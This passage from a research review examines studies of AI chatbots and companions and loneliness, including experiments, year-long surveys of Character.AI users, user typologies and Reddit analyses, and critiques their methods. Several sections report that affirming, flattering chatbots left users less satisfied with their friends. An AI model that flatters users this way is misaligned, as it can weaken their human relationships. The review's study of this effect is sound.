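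Their shorter experiments fit this account. In one, 228 people rated the support they would want in a personal situation, either from someone close to them or from AI. Those asked about someone close put much more weight on emotional support. In another, 391 people discussed such a situation with an affirming or a neutral chatbot, and the affirming one gave them more emotional support. In a third, 592 people considered what would happen if they now took the same problem to someone they would normally confide in. After talking to the affirming chatbot, people expected that being understood would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). Feeling that they had talked enough is a plausible first step towards not calling a friend.

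According to the mediation analysis, the narrower gap explains 41% of the drop in satisfaction. That figure may be too high because the researchers defined the gap as the difference between how understood people felt by others and by AI. Suppose Anna and Ben both feel moderately understood by their chatbots, but only Anna feels well understood by her friends. Ben's gap is smaller, and he is less satisfied with his social life for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If the sample contains many people like Anna and Ben, a small gap will go with low satisfaction for this reason alone. The affirming chatbot had no significant effect on how understood people felt by others, so it narrowed the gap mainly by making them feel more understood by AI. The analysis could therefore overstate how much this narrowing reduced satisfaction. This doubt is stronger because feeling understood by AI did not explain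 the drop in satisfaction when the researchers considered it by itself.

There is also evidence against the grievance explanation. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them worse at seeing that person's side, compared with one conversation with the neutral chatbot. This seems to conflict with Cheng's finding that people became surer they were right, though a person can feel more justified without thinking worse of the other party.

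#### The group without a chatbot

It is also unclear whether the affirming chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their friends or the neutral one raised it by making friends seem warm in comparison. The group without a chatbot could have helped to answer this, but its members completed only the first and last surveys, whereas chatbot users also answered questions every week. The paper's main results compare satisfaction only between users of different chatbots. They support the claim that affirming chatbots are worse for satisfaction than neutral ones, but not that people with an affirming chatbot would be happier with their friends if they had no chatbot.

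People may not choose the version that is better for their relationships. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the affirming one, compared with a third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. De Freitas and colleagues found that feeling heard probably explains much of the immediate relief that companions provide, so the quality that makes a chatbot comforting may also make friends seem less understanding later.

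### Changed behaviour and changed judgement

Zhao and colleagues found that people had more contact with others when they gave up AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found that an affirming chatbot changed how people felt about their contact with others, but not how much time they spent on it. These results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the affirming and neutral chatbot groups had the same schedule of conversations. If talking to a chatbot kept people away from their friends, it would have done so in both groups, leaving a difference close to zero.

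The studies also differed in how people used AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has one less reason to call their mother, but gets little sympathy that could make her seem unsympathetic by comparison. Asking whether to end a friendship may bring a lot of sympathy. The French trial involved personal conversations like this and found less contact with people, but it also compared AI users with people who carried on as usual, which is the comparison needed to detect displacement.

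The two American experiments can be compared most directly on satisfaction with social interactions, and their results point in the same direction. People who gave up AI became more satisfied by 0.14 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. People with an affirming chatbot were 0.20 standard deviations less satisfied than those with a neutral one. Lower satisfaction could also reduce contact later if people gradually stop calling friends whose company they enjoy less, but three weeks may be too short for that to happen.

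A companion app could plausibly have both effects, since it takes up time in the evening and usually offers a character who is on the user's side. Neither American experiment tested this. Zhao and colleagues studied people who mostly wanted help with tasks, and Ibrahim and colleagues assigned four conversations a week with a chatbot that kept no memory of previous conversations.

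## Studies that followed users for a year

The longest trials of chatbots described so far lasted four weeks, and both benefits and harms could take longer to appear. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times over a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Neither team assigned people to use or avoid a chatbot, so the value of both studies depends on how much repeated surveys can show about cause and effect.

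### What repeated surveys can show

A single survey cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely or whether lonely people turn to chatbots, which is called reverse causation. With two surveys, researchers can look at which change came first. The basic method uses a pair of equations:

loneliness at survey 2 = a × loneliness at survey 1 + b × chatbot use at survey 1

chatbot use at survey 2 = c × chatbot use at survey 1 + d × loneliness at survey 1

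The numbers a and c measure how much people stay the same. If b is positive, then among people who were equally lonely at the first survey, those who used chatbots more were lonelier at the second. If d is positive, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more than others who had started with the same level of use. Both b and d can be positive. Psychologists call this kind of model a cross-lagged panel model.

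Chatbot use that comes before loneliness does not necessarily cause it. A woman who senses that her marriage is failing may start confiding in a chatbot in March and be living alone by June because the marriage ended.

The model can also give a wrong result when nothing in people's lives has changed. Suppose Nadia usually rates her loneliness at 7 out of 10 and Paul usually rates his at 3. The first survey happens to reach Nadia in a good week and Paul in a bad one, and both answer 5. Nadia talks to a chatbot more than Paul does because she is generally lonelier. At the second survey, they are back to 7 and 3. The model treats them as equally lonely at the start, so the chatbot seems to have made Nadia lonelier. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* covers this kind of bias, which arises when an analysis ignores stable differences between people.

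One remedy is to compare each person's answers with that person's own average, so that Nadia's 7 counts as normal for her. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that this takes at least three surveys. Folk and Dunn had four, but Zhang and colleagues had only two. Psychologists still disagree about whether to remove stable differences. According to Hamaker's *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (2023), defenders of the basic model argue that many theories are about longer-lasting differences. For example, if five years with an AI companion slowly made someone lonelier, comparing their answers within a single year might miss it.

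Even the better analysis cannot account for causes that change over time. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, give the example of a party that makes someone talkative that evening and happy for several days. Talking a lot on Saturday then predicts happiness on Sunday, even after adjusting for how happy the person was on Saturday. Similarly, a man who moves to night shifts may start talking to a chatbot that same week because nobody he knows is awake, while his friendships take months to fade. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance determines who is assigned a chatbot, regardless of their working hours.

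Surveys taken months apart can also miss a real effect that fades within weeks. In *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026), 753 Finnish adults answered six surveys about internet use in general. When a person's problematic use rose, their loneliness was higher in the same survey, but neither predicted the other 6 or 12 months later.

### Four surveys of adults in four countries

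Folk and Dunn surveyed people four times, four months apart. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, and their average age was 40. Of these, 979 completed all four surveys and 466 completed three, so about a third completed only one or two.

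In each survey, participants said how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months, including regular social conversations and companionship as well as advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time. Participants also answered one question about how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt over the same period, and completed a broader measure of how socially connected they felt.

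| Measure of loneliness | Did a worse score predict more social chatbot use four months later? | Did more social chatbot use predict a worse score four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

Loneliness therefore predicted chatbot use on both measures. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is more consistent than the evidence that chatbot use predicts loneliness, which appeared on only one measure.

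Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, such as moving house, a breakup, a new relationship or becoming a parent. Such events could explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use only if they affected both, and they did not. People felt less connected after a breakup, for instance, but did not use chatbots more. Major life events are therefore unlikely to explain the link. This is weaker evidence against gradual changes, such as worsening depression or a fading friendship, which are hard to report as events.

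#### Why the two measures disagree

Elizabeth Dunn offers an explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She says feelings of isolation change fairly easily, but a sense of being socially connected is part of a person's self-image, which she would not expect chatbot use to reshape. On this view, the result for social connection does not show that chatbots are harmless, because such a stable measure would barely change in four months whatever people did.

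A less worrying explanation is that one question gives a noisier score than several. In the example of Nadia and Paul, noise in the first survey hid the fact that Nadia was lonelier than Paul from the start. A broader and steadier measure would have shown this, and the apparent harm would have disappeared, as the link from use to loneliness does in the right-hand column of the table. Noise could explain the pattern only to the extent that the analysis failed to separate people's usual level of loneliness from their good and bad weeks.

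The two results may also differ less than they seem to, because a link that is not significant can still exist.

Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and "urge caution" about strong conclusions. In exploratory work, researchers look for patterns instead of testing one prediction fixed beforehand, which creates more opportunities for a significant result to appear by chance. The table alone contains four such opportunities. To check whether chatbot use predicts isolation, researchers would need to choose that one test in advance and run it on a new sample.

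#### Whether loneliness and chatbot use feed each other

If isolation leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to isolation, a person could in principle get steadily worse. How far this goes depends on the strength of both links. *Physical activity, health, and life satisfaction* cites benchmarks for cross-lagged effects of 0.03 (small), 0.07 (moderate) and 0.12 (large), which reflect how often such values occur in published research rather than how much they matter. Suppose, for illustration, that both links were large and that someone's isolation rose by one standard deviation:

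extra isolation after one full circle = 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.014 standard deviations

Eight months later, the indirect effect through chatbot use would have added about a seventh of a point on the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale, if the standard deviation is 10. The next cycle would add almost nothing, so with links of ordinary size the effect fades instead of spiralling. Average social chatbot use also did not change significantly over the year, although a strong spiral should have increased it.

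Averages can hide a few people for whom the links are much stronger, and a cycle that repeats over days rather than months would not show up in this calculation. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who may also be the most vulnerable to further isolation.

#### Studies with the opposite result

Technology use does not always predict more loneliness. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* followed 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 and over through four surveys between 2011 and 2022. Those who used the internet more for social purposes were later slightly less lonely (−0.07), and loneliness did not predict later use. Social internet use in those years mostly meant contact with other people, so the contrast with chatbots fits the idea that it matters whether users are talking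 to a person or a chatbot.

In a shorter study, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The link between chatbot support and lower loneliness appeared among students with plenty of support from family and friends, but was not significant among those with little.

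This does not contradict Folk and Dunn, who measured how often people used chatbots, because a student can use one often without feeling supported, or feel well supported after a few conversations. Hu's analysis was also a version of the basic cross-lagged model, so part of the favourable result could come from students who generally feel supported, by chatbots and everyone else.

### A year with Character.AI

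Between September 2024 and September 2025, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a companion app where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and characters of their own making. All of them had already used it for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey.

The researchers measured use in three ways. For intensity, they combined daily time with responses to statements such as "Character chatbots have become part of my daily routine". For companionship use, they relied mainly on participants' own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots. For self-disclosure, they asked how freely participants felt they could talk about personal matters. The outcome was a six-question well-being score, which measures loneliness only indirectly because it combines "I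 feel lonely" with questions about satisfaction with life, good and bad moods, belonging and support.

Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the app. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their use at least partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, and they later used it more for companionship and confided in it more. This suggests that people who form a habit of using the app for other reasons can come to use it for companionship.

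Heavier use at the start was linked to worse well-being a year later only indirectly, through use at the time of the second survey. All figures in the table are in standard deviations. A minus sign in the well-being columns means a worse outcome, unlike in the tables of loneliness trials.

| Measure of use | Direct link from use at the start to later well-being | Link through continued use | Later use and time with people | Time with people and well-being | Link from later use to well-being through time with people |
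|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Companionship | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The links through continued use are small and only just significant, with p-values from 0.025 to 0.048. When the researchers instead measured companionship by asking people directly about their purposes, the link was not significant (p = 0.10).

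#### The path through time with people

The last three columns test displacement. Participants who used Character.AI more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives the size of the whole path:

−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024, or about −0.02 standard deviations

Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower, a difference linked to seeing fewer people. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about 0.2 points, too small a change for anyone to notice in their own life.

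Zhang and colleagues write that heavier users had lower well-being "mainly" because they spent less time with people, but their figures do not support this. The link between later intensity of use and well-being was −0.08 before they adjusted for time with people and −0.06 afterwards, so time with people accounts for only a little over a quarter of it. The remaining link was not significant (p = 0.07), but this does not show that it is zero. Among the 331 people who still used the app, the remaining link was −0.11 and clearly significant. If Character.AI does lower well-being, most of the harm must come from something other than less time with people.

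#### Three answers from the same day

The measures of current use, time with people and well-being in that path all come from the second survey. Zhang and colleagues did not ask about time with people in the first survey. The path therefore describes a single point in time, even though the two surveys were a year apart.

The steps could therefore run in any order. A man who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and fill his evenings with Character.AI, which would produce the same three correlations even if the app had no effect on him. The analysis adjusts later well-being for well-being a year earlier, which partly addresses this problem for the second step. But the figure of −0.17 for the first step is adjusted only for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the app, not for how they felt or how many people they saw at the start. Someone who has always seen few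 people and always liked chatbots would count as evidence of displacement.

The researchers tried to address the timing by simulating how much people might have used the app between the surveys, using a mixture of their first and second answers. The link between use and lower well-being held in every version, but it weakened as the first answers were given more weight. This would be expected if current unhappiness drives current use, although harm that appears and fades quickly would produce the same pattern.

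#### The people who did not return

The study lost 743 participants, or 63%. About 700 of them were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them, so most had not refused to continue. Compared with the people who dropped out, those who returned had used Character.AI less intensively at the start, had lower well-being, and were more often single. The heaviest users, whom people worry about most, were the most likely to be missing.

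These losses also distort simple comparisons between the surveys. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. This difference doesn't by itself show that Character.AI users became less satisfied, because the first average covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only the 439 who returned, who were less happy to begin with.

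Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction that estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results for it. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but doesn't otherwise affect their lives. They used the number of paid tasks each person had completed on Prolific. Someone who spends whole days on online surveys may well see fewer people than others do, and if so, the correction could introduce an error of its own.

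### Which explanations remain open

Chatbot use may make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn's result for emotional isolation supports this, and so does some experimental evidence. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. In the French trial, daily personal conversations with AI increased loneliness. These experiments make harm more plausible than the year-long surveys could alone, but they also suggest that the average harm is small.

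Loneliness may instead drive chatbot use. Folk and Dunn found this on both of their measures, and it could account for most of what Zhang and colleagues observed in their second survey. Reverse causation can mislead researchers even when they know participants' starting scores. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a critique of the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, gives the example of a hypothetical participant named Jonny, whose loneliness falls from 32, the top of the scale, to 22. He is still lonelier than most other people, so if he used the chatbot heavily, a comparison of final scores alone would wrongly count him as evidence of harm. Adjusting for his starting score removes much of this error, but some remains if that score was inaccurate.

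A third factor, such as depression, illness, unsociable working hours or a move to remote work, could both make a person lonelier and give them more time or reason to talk to a chatbot. Folk and Dunn's questions about life events make some such explanations less likely, but no list of questions can cover them all.

The three explanations can all be true of the same person, and the last two make chatbots look worse than they are. People who take sleeping pills sleep badly on average, even if the pills work, because good sleepers do not take them. A modest benefit from AI companions could be hidden in the same way. It would be especially hard to see in the study of Character.AI, because half the participants had used the app for more than a year before the first survey, and any relief they got from starting to use it came before then. A benefit as large as the −0.41 found for older programmes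 after one to six months would have been harder to miss in Folk and Dunn's sample, which included many people who did not use chatbots socially.

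## Surveys, interviews and online posts of companion users

A one-time survey can show who uses AI companions, what they use them for and what they believe the companions do for them. It does not establish whether the loneliness or the companion came first, but it can include people whom trials miss, such as those who have talked to the same character every night for two years.

### Who turns to chatbots for company

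*Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage* (Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,663 adults in six European countries, conducted in autumn 2023. It compares people who used a "chatbot friend", such as Replika or Snapchat's My AI, with people who did not. The numbers of users in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Country | Share using a social chatbot | Approximate number of users | Were users significantly more distressed? | Were users significantly lonelier? |
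|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 17.9% | 197 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 14.7% | 149 | Yes | Yes |
| Poland | 12.7% | 123 | Yes | Yes |
| Finland | 12.2% | 134 | Yes | No |
| Germany | 9.7% | 87 | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | 8.7% | 51 | Yes | No |

The Irish survey had so few users that it could easily have missed a link with loneliness. That explanation is less convincing for Finland, which had more users than Germany. The link with distress, which the researchers measured with questions about feeling nervous, depressed or calm over the past month, was more consistent. A person who is anxious about work or money may want someone to talk to even if they don't lack company.

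Newer surveys support the view that people go to chatbots because they are upset, which would make users more distressed than non-users even if the chatbots help. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,641 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and five other European countries about using AI for emotional support. Leiden University (2026) reports that most of those who did so wanted help with stress and anxiety, and that problems with a partner were also common.

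Chatbot use was not linked to how often people met others face to face in any of the six countries. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists observe “striking” link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress*, takes this as a sign that chatbots exist alongside human contact and do not necessarily replace it. The evidence is weak because the analysis grouped people who had tried My AI a few times with people who used Replika several times a day, which would make a small displacement effect like those in the experiments hard to detect.

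Young people also seem to confide in both AI and people. Marianas Variety's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* covers an early 2026 survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. More than three in five AI users called it a "life adviser" or a "confidant". Respondents still found people close to them the easiest to talk to, with 68% saying it was easy to discuss things with friends and 61% with parents.

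### Character.AI users and their conversations

The most detailed survey of companion users comes from Stanford University. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. It used the same eligibility rules and six-question well-being score as the team's year-long follow-up. The two samples probably overlap, so the studies should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

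Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their chatbots in a few words. People may underreport companionship because it is embarrassing, or may come for entertainment and grow attached. They may also be describing a character's role in a story. For example, a user whose character plays a boyfriend might write "boyfriend" without feeling that they have one.

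The researchers also collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 participants, who each received $20 for sharing them. One language model summarised the sessions and another sorted the summaries by theme. Emotional and social support appeared in 80.3% of sessions, romantic role-play in 68.0% and dark or taboo role-play in 30.7%.

The 80.3% figure calls for some caution. The supplement to the published paper, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), gives examples of each theme. In one "support" session, a user talks about a difficult childhood and neglectful parents. In another, the user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during an ongoing conflict, which reads like a scene from a fantasy story. Fiction can still comfort people, but counting it overstates how many users are asking for help with their own lives.

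Participants who shared their chats had lower well-being, confided more in chatbots and were more often single than those who did not. They could also choose which conversations to submit. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences, but the transcripts are still better evidence of what can happen in such chats than of how often it happens.

#### How large the differences in well-being were

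People who used Character.AI for companionship had lower well-being than other users, whichever of the three measures of companionship was used. The well-being score runs from 1 to 7, and loneliness is one of its six items. The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but the baseline of about 4.6 in the same models implies that well-being stayed on its original scale, so the differences below are in points on that scale.

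| Measure of companionship use | Adjusted for intensity of use (95% interval) | Adjusted for network size instead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship was the main purpose | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) | −0.22 (−0.44 to 0.00) |
| Relationship described in such terms | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) | −0.14 (−0.28 to 0.00) |
| Larger share of companionship sessions in donated chats | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) | −0.27 (−0.43 to −0.11) |

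Half a point is about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the width of the intervals. On the first two measures, the difference roughly halves in the right-hand column, partly because people with few close friends and relatives were less happy and also more likely to want companionship from a chatbot.

The other reason is that the intensity scale measures more than time spent with chatbots. Participants also rated whether they were proud to tell people that they used chatbots, and how many chatbots they could talk to about private matters. Across the whole survey, higher intensity went with higher well-being (0.27 points per standard deviation). Adjusting for intensity therefore compares companionship users with other users who were just as enthusiastic and, as a group, fairly happy.

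#### Intensity and self-disclosure

Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between companionship users and others was wider among people who used the app more intensively. That could suggest that heavy companionship users were the unhappiest of all, but adding the published coefficients gives a different picture:

change in well-being per standard deviation of intensity, other users = +0.30

change in well-being per standard deviation of intensity, companionship users = 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

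Among people who used Character.AI for companionship, heavy users were about as happy as light users. Heavy use was associated with greater happiness in people who came for other reasons, such as entertainment, so the gap between the two groups was wider among heavy users.

Self-disclosure has a more worrying pattern.

change in well-being per standard deviation of self-disclosure, other users = +0.08

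change in well-being per standard deviation of self-disclosure, companionship users = 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30

Among people who used chatbots for companionship, those who confided more had lower well-being. Between people, disclosure usually goes with closeness and better well-being, provided the listener responds well. Confiding in a chatbot might lower well-being if the chatbot responds badly or the user is left feeling exposed, but people in trouble also have more to confide. Among the most personal messages, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. People who wrote such messages could have low well-being even if writing them did no harm.

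Both patterns appeared only when the researchers defined companionship by main purpose, which put just 133 people in the companionship group. Under the broader definition, based on participants' own descriptions, the extra link was 0.01 for intensity and −0.11 for disclosure, and neither was significant.

#### People with few friends

The Stanford survey does not clearly support the assumption, made in many discussions of AI companions, that isolated people benefit most since they have the least human company to lose. It also does not clearly support the assumption in other discussions that isolated people are in the most danger.

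Participants reported how many relatives and friends they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. Those with fewer were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship (3 percentage points per standard deviation) and confided in chatbots more. But the link between companionship use and well-being did not differ significantly with network size (0.07, interval −0.14 to 0.28, p = 0.51), though the interval is wide enough to include a moderate difference in either direction. Users with few friends were unhappy whether or not they used chatbots mainly for companionship.

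Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) gives a different account. According to this announcement, intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being. The paper's own model points the other way:

| Close network | Change in well-being per standard deviation of intensity |
|---|---|
| Small (one standard deviation below average) | 0.25 + 0.11 = +0.36 |
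| Average | +0.25 |
| Large (one standard deviation above average) | 0.25 − 0.11 = +0.14 |

People with small networks had lower well-being than people with large ones. Among people with small networks, however, intensive users had higher well-being than light users, and by a larger margin than among people with many friends. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefits of having friends. It could also mean that heavy use helps people who have few friends, but a single survey cannot show that the app caused either effect.

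In the announcement, the computer scientist Diyi Yang, whose lab the researchers worked in, says that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey did not measure anyone's loneliness before they used AI, so it cannot support this claim.

### Types of users

Averages like these can combine people for whom companions do quite different things. Several teams have therefore sorted users into types.

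For *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 people who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Most used My AI, Character.AI or Replika, typically for less than half an hour at a time. Curiosity about the technology was the most common reason for starting; as one user put it, "I wanted to see if it could actually emulate a real person." About 12% had started for companionship.

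Longer sessions were linked to slightly more loneliness on an eight-item UCLA scale (a correlation of 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the differences in loneliness between people). How often people used the chatbot was not significantly linked to loneliness. A fuller model accounted for half of the differences in loneliness, mainly through factors other than the chatbot. Loneliness was higher in people prone to negative emotions (0.36) and lower in people with larger social networks (−0.32). Problematic use, which includes losing control over one's use and feeling bad without the chatbot, was also linked to more loneliness (0.17). With these factors included, session length was no longer significantly linked to loneliness (0.06).

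Liu and colleagues then used a computer method to group people with similar answers, and settled on seven types. The last three columns show how many standard deviations each type was from the average user.

| Type | Share of users | Session length | Problematic use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | +0.19 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | +0.68 | +0.75 | −0.24 |
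| Lonely light users | 15% | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | −0.27 | +0.59 | +0.68 |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | −0.31 | −1.00 | −0.54 |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | −0.52 | +0.14 | +0.70 |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | −0.60 | −0.56 | −0.01 |

The user types in the second and fourth rows both scored high on problematic use. But the fulfilled dependent users were less lonely than average and had adequate social lives, while the lonely moderate users had few social contacts and preferred chatbots to people. Liu and colleagues conclude that similar use can lead to very different outcomes.

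"Lead to" is too strong. The researchers used loneliness to create the types, so some types were bound to be lonelier than others. The types also overlap heavily. On a common measure that is near 1 for clearly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, they scored −0.04. Many participants were about as close to another type as to their own. The table is a useful reminder that heavy users are not necessarily lonely, but an app could not safely use it to decide which customers are at risk.

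#### The closest bonds and the least loneliness

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three quarters of them with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. They grouped people by how close they felt to the AI, how enriching and how useful they found it, and how capable of feeling they thought it was. They did not use loneliness to form the groups, so a difference in loneliness between them is more informative than in Liu and colleagues' typology.

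| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness (1–7) | Sense of connection from using the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian (least close) | 8% | 4.05 | 2.67 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Intimate-casual | 36% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Intimate-bonded (closest) | 7% | 2.63 | 6.00 |

The people with the closest bonds were the least lonely, but there were only about 30 of them. Profile explained just 4% of the differences in loneliness, compared with 34% of the differences in sense of connection. The higher figure is unsurprising, because people who say they feel close to an AI will naturally also say it makes them feel connected.

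A close bond may reduce loneliness, or less lonely people may find it easier to bond with anyone or anything, as the theory of maladaptive social cognition would predict. Devoted users may also count the AI as company when they answer the short UCLA form. These users did not need to believe that the AI had feelings, since even the most bonded group averaged 3.94 out of 7 on that question, just below the midpoint.

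A Chinese survey had the opposite result. In *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,090 people by the kinds of support they got from AI. The 378 who got the most emotional support and company from it averaged 1.73 on well-being, compared with 3.60 for the 154 who got the least support of any kind.

That gap is about three standard deviations, which is implausibly large for two groups of ordinary AI users. The group that relied on AI most for emotional support also reported the lowest need for support from other people, although the researchers suggest that such users turn to AI because they lack human support. The two halves of the questionnaire may have been scored in opposite directions, which could explain these results. Wang-Sun and colleagues ran no significance tests on these differences and present them as exploratory, so the result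 deserves little weight until someone replicates it.

### Users who credit a companion with helping

In the best-known favourable survey, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika in the GPT-3 era. The students were lonelier than typical students, yet felt they had a lot of social support. Many treated Replika as a friend, a therapist and a mirror for their own thinking at the same time. About 3% of the students (roughly 30) reported that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

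These thirty reports matter because a person in crisis is better placed than anyone else to describe what they did that night and whom they talked to. Companies and researchers have often cited the result as evidence that companions can help to prevent suicide, but that claim needs much stronger evidence. Suicidal thoughts often pass, so some of the students might have recovered without Replika, after calling a friend or going to sleep. The survey also could not count people who felt worse after talking to Replika and deleted it, or who did not survive. It shows that some users experienced Replika as life-saving, but not that Replika lowers the suicide rate among its users. Replika at that time also differed from today's companions in its abilities and safeguards.

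Newer research by Varqa Shamsi Bahar of Durham University and colleagues proposes a reason why some companions help. It is described in ResponseSource's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*, a press release of November 2026. The researchers interviewed or surveyed 1,447 people in Britain and the United States in one qualitative and four quantitative studies. Their central idea is "synthetic mindfulness", the impression that a companion is attentive, responsive and does not judge. Users with that impression felt more accepted and more worthy of attention, and these feelings were associated with less loneliness.

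According to the title of the release, companions reduce loneliness, but the text describes the feelings as "associated with" lower loneliness. The release mentions neither random assignment nor a group without a companion, and it gives no effect sizes. The findings fit the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues on feeling heard, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that cheerful people give high ratings to their companion, themselves and their social lives. Bahar thinks companions may be particularly helpful during temporary loneliness, for example after a move, but should not become a long-term substitute for people.

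The favourable and unfavourable surveys disagree less than their headlines suggest, because their questions differ. Researchers tend to find unhappy users when they ask whether people seek company from a chatbot, as in the Stanford survey, and less lonely users when they ask whether people get something from it, as Sahandi and Banks and the Durham team did. A person can seek company from a chatbot and be disappointed. Both patterns could also arise if the chatbot had no effect, since lonely people look for company and contented people give good reviews.

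### Two years of Reddit posts

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to avoid both problems by studying what Replika users had already written on Reddit. They collected everything that people who used phrases such as "my Replika" had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. The analysis covered nearly 2,000 users, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

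This is a quasi-experiment: the researchers could not assign anyone to use Replika, so they constructed comparison groups afterwards. One group posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, another in forums about voice assistants, and a third did not post about AI at all. Within these groups, the researchers compared Replika users with people who had posted about as often, used similar words and shown similar signs of distress before. They then calculated what statisticians call a difference in differences:

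effect = (Replika users' change from before to after) − (comparison group's change from before to after)

In an invented example, the share of lonely posts rises from 2% to 4% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.5% in the comparison group. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a pandemic or an election.

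Yuan and colleagues found mixed effects. After people began posting about Replika, they wrote more about relationships and expressed more grief. They also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups did.

#### Why the posts may exaggerate the harm

The method assumes that Replika users would otherwise have changed in the same way as the people they were matched with. That assumption fails if something happened to users just before they started using the app, such as a separation. Matching on the year before would barely account for the event, and the gloomy posts that followed would count as an effect of the app.

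HIIT reports that the people researchers interviewed often turned to AI companions during periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown.

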